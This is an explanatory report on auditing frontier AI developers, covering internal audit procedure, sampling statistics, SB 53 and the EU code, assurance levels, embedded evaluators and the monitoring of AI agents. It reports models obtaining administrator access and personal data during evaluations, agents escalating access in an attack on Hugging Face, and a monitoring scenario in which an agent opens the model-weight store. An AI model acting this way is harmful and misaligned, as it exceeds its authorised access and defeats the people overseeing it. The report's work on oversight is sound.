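Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but the audit plan needs more frequent attention. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely, and in November it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A plan written that summer would have ranked the risk too low by winter. Gomez and colleagues recommend revising the plan during the year and keeping some capacity for unplanned reviews, which can take six to eight weeks. They don't recommend auditing everything every quarter, because the interviews and document requests would take safety staff away from safety work.

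### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer requires two people other than the author to approve every change to a safety filter, and staff and AI agents made 2,000 such changes last year. A compliance audit of this rule has eight steps:

1. List and rank the risks. Auditors often score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A weakened filter that helps someone to build a weapon might score 3 × 5 = 15, and a frequent but milder fault 5 × 3 = 15. The equal totals hide the fact that only the first could kill thousands of people, so auditors should also rank by impact alone.
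2. Obtain the board's approval of the plan. For each serious risk, the chief audit executive traces how the harm could come about and marks the controls that should interrupt it, such as the tests, the filter, monitoring and the release decision. The plan names the controls to audit this year and the working days for each. In the sample plan that Gomez and colleagues give, an audit of a filter's effectiveness takes 100 days. Once the board has approved the plan, managers can't quietly drop an awkward audit.
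3. Fix the rule. Before they look at any evidence, the auditors write down what counts as a breach. They decide, for example, whether an AI agent's approval counts, whether both approvals must apply to the final version, and how soon someone must review an emergency change. If they settle these points afterwards, managers can argue every breach away.
4. Test the design. On a test copy of the system, the auditors try to release a change with one approval, to approve a change from a second account of their own, and to edit the running filter directly. One success is enough to show that the design is deficient.
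5. Test the operation. They draw a sample of last year's changes and check that each had two valid approvals before release. They also ask approvers to explain what they checked.
6. Write the finding, which states the rule, the fact, the cause and the effect.
7. Obtain management's answer. The managers may dispute the facts, or agree to a remedy with a named owner and a date. If they choose to live with the risk, they say so in writing and the board sees it.
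8. Follow up. After the agreed date, the auditors test new changes instead of accepting a memo which reports that the problem is solved.

The finding in this example might read as follows:

- Rule: two people other than the author must approve every change to a safety filter.
- Fact: 3 of the 59 changes in the sample had only one approval. All three date from weekends.
- Cause: engineers on weekend duty have administrator rights, which let them skip the check, and nobody reviews their changes on Monday.
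- Effect: one person can weaken the filter unnoticed. One of the three changes switched off a rule about toxins for six hours.

The cause is the most useful part of a finding because it determines the remedy. If the auditors had reported only the missing approvals, managers might have sent everyone a reminder, and the weekend engineers would have kept their rights. A sample finding from Gomez and colleagues has the same structure but concerns a different control. Incident investigators could not work out what had gone wrong because the company's routine deletion had already removed the conversations. The remedy is to keep flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days.

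A case at Anthropic shows why a control's design and operation need separate tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that four of the company's models reached real computer systems during security evaluations. One of them found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained personal data. According to Anthropic, an outside testing partner had left internet access on, although the instructions required it to be off. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

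An auditor who read those instructions would have found nothing wrong. Finding the failure required trying to open a web page on the partner's test machines. The audit plan therefore has to include contractors that operate a control on the developer's behalf.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors pick 59 of the 2,000 changes at random and find no breach. If 5% of all changes had broken the rule, the chance of drawing 59 clean ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. With 58 changes the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

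A rate just below 5% would still mean almost 100 breaches in the year. If the true rate is 1%, or 20 breaches, the auditors have about a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of finding none in their sample.

Ruling out lower rates takes much larger samples:

| Breach rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean changes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a very large number of changes. With only 2,000, the auditors would have to check about 1,550 to rule out a rate of 0.1%, or two breaches, so they might as well check them all.

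The calculation also assumes that the auditors choose changes at random and recognise every breach in the sample. If they announce the audit and then take the latest 59 changes, they learn how staff behave when expecting an audit. If they overlook half of the breaches in the sample, finding none shows only that the rate is below about 10%.

Sampling is the wrong way to look for rare and severe failures. Suppose that one night an engineer switched off the filter for biological weapons without approval. A sample of 59 from 2,000 changes would have only a 3% chance of including that one. The sample would give a fair picture of the staff's habits, but proper review of the other 1,999 changes would not offset the harm from this one.

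Auditors can do better here because the records are digital. A program can compare all 2,000 changes with their approvals in minutes, and running it every day is a simple form of what Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing. The auditors can then spend their time checking whether the approvers read what they approved, which can't be done by the program. They should also examine every emergency change, every use of administrator rights, and a random sample of the rest.

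Even a check of every listed change misses changes that aren't on the list. The approval software lists only the changes that went through it, so if an administrator edited the filter directly on a live server, neither the sample nor the program can find that edit. The auditors need a second list from another source, such as the results of regular hash checks on the live servers.

None of this undoes a severe breach that has already happened. For the most dangerous changes, the fourth step of the audit, in which the auditors try to defeat the control, therefore matters more than the fifth. An approval system that refuses every unapproved change stops such a change to the filter before it can cause a breach.

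### Which developers have an internal audit team

Schuett wrote in 2024 that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that a company might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside groups tested particular models and certifiers examined security, but they saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Neither paper identifies a team at OpenAI that does these checks.

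Some AI developers belong to large listed companies with internal audit teams. At Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta, the charter of the board's audit committee makes it responsible for overseeing such a team. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so these teams may never have examined a test for dangerous abilities or the protection of model weights.

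The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set one up. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. The New York rule requires auditors to report on risk management and internal control in general, so a company could comply without auditing its AI safety work.

Anthropic has chosen to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public sale of shares, on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

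The planned ownership structure determines who chooses the board that any internal auditor would report to. A trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company will generally elect the majority of directors, although a separate company, whose first members are the seven founders, will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An auditor with bad news would therefore report to a board whose majority the managers had not picked. This is an advantage, but it helps with safety only if the board has an audit team and tells it to examine safety, which the voting rules don't guarantee.

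A developer could easily remove doubt about its internal audit by publishing three facts that would not help an attacker: whom its chief audit executive reports to, whether the board's audit plan covers the safety framework, and how many serious findings are past their deadline.

### Whether managers can ignore, influence or outwit the auditors

Internal auditors stay out of management's decisions, so they can't stop a release. Managers can agree with a finding, promise a remedy and do nothing. The usual defence is to give the board a list of overdue remedies with the name of the manager responsible for each. The board can also forbid any release while the remedy for a serious finding on the relevant safeguards is overdue. If the board itself prefers not to know, internal auditors can't solve the problem, and only someone outside the company can help.

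Auditors also depend on the company for their pay. This conflict of interest may be worse than usual at an AI developer, since such companies often pay staff partly in shares. International Business Times Australia cites media estimates that Anthropic is worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. An auditor with shares in such a company could lose more than a year's pay if her report delays a major release. The board can reduce this conflict by hiring, paying and dismissing the chief audit executive itself, and by paying the auditors in cash.

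Employees sometimes expose their own superiors. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, and her team found that managers had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated the company's profits. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon made the fraud public. The case supports both sides of the argument, because her direct access to the board helped expose the fraud, but the false entries had begun more than a year earlier.

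The objection about skill is partly right. An auditor can discover that a change had one approval instead of two, or that a departed employee can still access the model weights, without knowing machine learning, but needs that knowledge to judge whether a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons was hard enough. Outside specialists can provide this expertise, though someone on the permanent team must know enough to ask them the right questions and notice a weak answer.

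Studies of other companies give some support to internal audit. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Matthew Ege (2015) combined measures such as the auditors' experience, training and independence into a quality score. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have a case of management misconduct, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the external auditor. Ege could count only misconduct that came to light. Honest managers may also be more willing to pay for good auditors, in which case the auditors would account for less of the difference in misconduct.

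Schuett cites further studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better information security. The information security finding is the most relevant to protecting model weights. Another study he cites found a decline in perceived risk, but this is weaker evidence because managers may feel safer after an audit even if the actual risk has not fallen. Most of this research concerns money and fraud, where auditors have decades of experience in recognising breaches. None of the studies measures whether internal audit prevents a dangerous release.

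Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) found that internal auditors improved the quality of financial reports only when they were both competent and independent. If the same holds for AI, a developer would gain little from staffing its audit team with a brilliant researcher who audits her former manager's tests and still reports to him, or with an independent accountant who can't tell a hard test from an easy one.

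## Legal duties, public commitments and external audit

An internal auditor can do little if the board does not want to know what the audit finds. An external audit can also inform a regulator, an insurer or the public, but the auditor still needs a rule to compare the developer's conduct with. That rule may come from a law, a code the developer has signed, or the developer's own safety framework.

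A developer can lobby against a law but can't change it, and it can withdraw from a voluntary code. It can rewrite its own framework at any time, so an auditor has to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

### Why an auditor cannot check a vague promise

Suppose a developer promises to "test every model thoroughly before release and apply appropriate safeguards". It tests a new model for a week, finds that the model sometimes helps with dangerous chemistry, adds a filter and releases it. An auditor could read every record of that week and still not know whether the company kept its promise, because the promise does not define how much testing counts as thorough.

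Now suppose the developer had promised the following:

- Before any customer can use a model, a team that did not train it puts 2,000 stored questions to the exact version that the company will release.
- If more than 10 answers are dangerous, the company does not release the model until a later version passes.
- The safety team sends the result to the board at least three days before release.

The auditor can compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the released one, count the dangerous answers and look up the date of the message. If engineers tested the model on 3 May, trained it further on 5 May and released it on 8 May without testing it again, the company broke its promise.

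A precise rule can still be a bad one. The developer could choose 2,000 easy questions, pass every time and get a clean report from an auditor who checks only compliance.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. The pledge was too vague to audit, because an intern and a head of research are both employees but can open very different files. When OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, the blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access was nothing like employee level. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of a different commitment and did not mention Altman's pledge.

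METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had suggested a more exact test in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. An auditor could check this by comparing the evaluators' permissions with those of such an employee.

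### The laws and codes that now apply

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that did not sign must still show that they obey the Act.

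Under the code's commitment on responsibility and governance, signatories agree to give the people in its four roles, from oversight to assurance, enough staff, information and computing power. An auditor can check much of this from board minutes and budgets. Signatories also commit to promote a "healthy" risk culture. The code makes this term less vague by listing signs to look for, including anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

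California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights, use outside assessors and make sure staff carry out the framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

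*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, explains why the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify it. AI changes so quickly that rules written early may be wrong and rules written late may be useless.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Previously, a framework was only a statement of intent. However, the law sets no minimum level of safety and does not require an outside audit. It may also encourage companies to write vague commitments, because the state can punish a missed deadline or an exceeded limit but will struggle to prove that safeguards were not "appropriate". The penalty is too small to change this incentive much, since $1 million is 0.01% of $10 billion in revenue.

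Two other Californian bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither bill was law when SB 53 took effect.

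*Trust but Verify* notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, much less time than California allows. The Illinois measure is SB 315.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. Companies can interpret such terms in their own favour. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, although the company itself negotiated what those assessors may examine.

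### How Anthropic changed its own rule on pausing

A company can relax a safety rule that it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

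Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful ones carried on and overtook it. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards it had planned would need help from governments and the rest of the industry. It added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

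Critics answered that a promise to stop matters most when competition makes stopping difficult, which is when the new version lets Anthropic continue. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the greater openness but warned in *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic has weakened the rule that could have burdened it most. An auditor could check the old rule fairly directly, by asking whether the safeguards were in place when the model reached the threshold. Now the auditor would also have to know how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, and their most advanced models are secret. However, the Risk Reports make the company's reasoning easier for outsiders to check. METR lists two reviews of the August 2026 report, one on misbehaviour by AI systems in high-stakes settings and one on the risks of automating AI research.

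SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law can therefore punish a company for secretly ignoring its framework, but not for openly weakening it.

### Disputes and ratings

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has kept a promise about its safety framework if the promise has a deadline. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline and published the framework in August.

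A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was harder to settle. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage. The group also alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had obeyed the law.

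Both readings were possible, so an auditor could not have determined which one was right, even with full access to OpenAI's computers. The company had written the sentence and was now interpreting it. An auditor could have prevented the dispute by asking before the release exactly which conditions triggered which safeguards.

Ratings of developers reach more people than audits do. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published by a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. A panel of experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

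The index's grades depend on published documents and on answers from the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from an earlier edition of the index, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates. The raters could not inspect what the assessors were able to do with those versions. The index is a better guide to what companies say than to whether they follow their rules, and a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy that its staff ignore.

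### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
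| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything that the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of models, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and breaches in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
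| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision and interview anyone relevant | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, and hardware and logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

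At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the company's AI helps with new cyberattacks. At the second, they could report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

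The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors judge one part of a company correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Auditors may approve the public chatbot without seeing an internal research model that has wider permissions, or test a filter that an engineer loosens the following week. They may find each component safe when the combination is unsafe, or find the public service secure when the model weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

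The paper estimated, with much uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at the highest two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, for which access and skilled people are scarcer than money. The paper judged that only the first level was achievable in January 2026, that the second could follow by mid-2026, and that the third and fourth might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

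Some outside tests before release have been shorter than the time envisaged for even the first level. miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. A week may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result.

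The levels are a proposal, and no accident record yet shows that companies audited at higher levels are safer. The people behind the levels also have an interest in the idea. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute, AVERI, to promote such audits. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The scheme is still useful because it makes auditors state what they did not check.

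### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Outside testing used to mean mainly that a developer gave specialists access to a model before release, a practice that OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces back to GPT-4. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow a model through its training, see how managers make decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can also verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

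Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and an agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
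|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | One training run; the scope of a second assessment was still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI staff use |
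| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of models |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
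| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their behaviour and their safeguards | An early stage, with narrower access and publication rights than METR has |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them.

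The OpenAI agreements give assessors deeper access than a week with a finished model would. Apollo can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and METR can choose its own priorities within the training run. But thezvi points out that none of the first assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance audit would. Transluce and OpenAI plan to come closer to this in early 2027, with a study of about eight weeks that includes how test results affect decisions to release a model.

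OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may interview. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who work on a safeguard know that it has a serious fault. If Apollo picked 8 of the 100 at random, it would have about a 58% chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If OpenAI picks the 8, the chance may be zero, and the auditors can't tell from the interviews whether all 10 were left out. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to hide anything, because managers naturally choose people who present the work well.

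Apollo is also restricted in publishing what employees say. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for two days, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes the interviews much less useful where records are missing.

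Companies have legitimate reasons for some restrictions on external evaluators. An evaluator who works at several developers could carry trade secrets from one to another, and a public report on a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to maintain security, to protect intellectual property or when providing it is technically infeasible. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. In many cases, Apollo still has to take OpenAI's word for the reason, because it can't see what the company withheld.

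A redaction does less damage when readers know about it. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test an internal safety system. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose which passages OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards on its live systems, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, which is the last step in the approval-rule audit described earlier.

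Terms for a report on several companies can be even weaker. Any company in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR let companies redact non-public information and disclosed redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent them the draft a week before publication to notify them, without asking for approval. Readers can learn a lot from such a report about the companies that stayed, but a company with something to hide could easily have withdrawn.

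Auditors also need enough time and staff to use the access they are given. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

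### The dispute over evaluators with other business

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

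Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an evaluator who finds a serious fault could harm a product that Accenture helps to sell.

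Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly on the grounds that the work is urgent and someone has to pay for it now, but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still have an interest in selling Anthropic's products. Under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an audit paid for directly by the audited company could not reach the third level, whatever access the evaluators had.

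Non-profits can have conflicts of interest too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to do its work may hesitate to offend that developer, even if it takes no money.

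Chiodo describes auditors working inside the company who get a desk and a badge, join the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. Rotating evaluators would weaken such friendships, but each new person would need time to learn the company's systems.

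### What happened when researchers changed who paid the auditor

An experiment in India tested whether these conflicts affect what auditors report. In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. In the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

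- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The difference persisted when the researchers compared the same auditing firms under both systems, so it did not depend on finding more honest firms.

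The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could punish factories with very high readings, so accurate reports gave the owners of those factories a reason to clean up. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, so a developer that adopted only one of them can't assume it would get the whole effect.

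A second study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), measured harm directly. California's workplace safety agency had inspected some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales.

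The fall in cost matters because Levine and Toffel had earlier found no such improvement from ISO 9001 certification. Random selection also strengthens this evidence, since careful companies could not volunteer for inspection. However, the inspectors looked for known hazards and could impose fines, while an embedded evaluator often looks for dangers that nobody has yet defined and can only report them.

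AI audits currently share few of the features that these studies tested:

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | California's inspections | AI evaluators in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The researchers, at random | The state | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The state | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no fee |
| Who chooses what to examine | The regulator sets the measurements | The inspectors | The developer and evaluator agree on it |
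| Repeat checks on the examiner | Yes, on a random sample | Not part of the study | No regular system |
| Who can punish a bad result | The regulator | The state | Nobody under the agreements; a state or the EU if the company also broke a law |

METR refuses payment, which removes the simplest conflict of interest, and it can dispute Anthropic's redactions, which gives it some protection that auditors under Gujarat's old system lacked. But Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose all four of its evaluators. A developer that dislikes a report can choose someone else next year without giving a reason.

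Developers could copy some of Gujarat's changes without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund run by an independent body, which would assign evaluators and set their fees. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had many auditing firms that could measure dust in a chimney, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. A lottery would often pick the same evaluator, and specialists can't easily replace each other.

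Repeat checks would work well for questions with a definite answer. A second team could confirm that the released model has the same hash as the tested one, or that two people approved a change to a filter, and count the first team's mistakes. It could not do this for a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers, because two competent teams might disagree for good reasons. Paying auditors by how often they agree on such judgements would encourage them to give the conventional answer.

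## Monitoring, board oversight and reports from staff

Monitoring is the continuous observation of people or systems to detect trouble. Developers need it because an evaluator who repeats a hash check a month later cannot stop what an AI agent does in the meantime. Examples include a program that tracks who opens the model weights and a sweep for hidden recorders, like the one that found a device at OpenAI.

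Oversight is the authority and duty to judge what monitoring finds and to stop or change the work. A company needs both monitoring and oversight, because alerts achieve nothing if nobody reads them, and a board that can halt any project will probably act too late if it hears only what executives choose to tell it.

### The path of an alert

Suppose that at 2:14 on a Sunday morning, an AI agent with the job of repairing a billing program opens the store that holds the model weights. Stopping it takes several steps:

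1. The store records the event in a log. The agent must have no way to edit that log.
2. A detector compares the event with the agent's task and raises an alert. The detector may be a simple rule, or another AI model that reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.
3. A person on call reads the alert and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a billing file that someone saved in the wrong place.
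4. Someone with authority stops the agent, along with any others that may be doing the same thing.
5. The board hears about serious cases and about patterns, such as a third case in a month with the same cause.

An agent would run for 5 hours and 15 minutes before being stopped if its log took 1 minute to reach the detector, the detector took 4 minutes, the alert waited 3 hours in a queue, reading it took 10 minutes, and finding a director allowed to stop the agent took 2 hours. Letting the person on call stop the agent would save 2 hours, while making the detector four times as fast would save only 3 minutes.

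Delays of hours matter because agents work quickly. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. People at a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In the fastest and most serious cases, software has to stop the agent first, and a person can then decide whether to restart it.

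### How many people it takes to read the alerts

Suppose the detectors raise 5,000 alerts a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each. Reviewing them all takes about 833 hours a day. A reviewer who spends six hours of a shift reading alerts gets through 36, so the company needs about 139 reviewers on duty each day, and about 194 on the payroll if each works five days a week.

With only 20 reviewers on duty, the company reads 720 of the 5,000 daily alerts, or 14%. If 5 of the 5,000 are real and the reviewers choose at random, they will read an average of 0.7 real alerts a day and leave more than four unread.

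Because real trouble is rare, nearly every alert is false, as with background checks. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a reviewer sees a real one about every 28 shifts and may well have stopped expecting it. Airports have the same problem with X-ray screening, and some insert false images of weapons among the real bags to keep screeners attentive and measure how many they miss. A developer can plant test alerts for the same purposes.

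There are several ways to reduce the load:

- The company can group alerts. If the 5,000 come from 400 separate episodes and a reviewer can judge each episode in ten minutes, 12 reviewers a day are enough.
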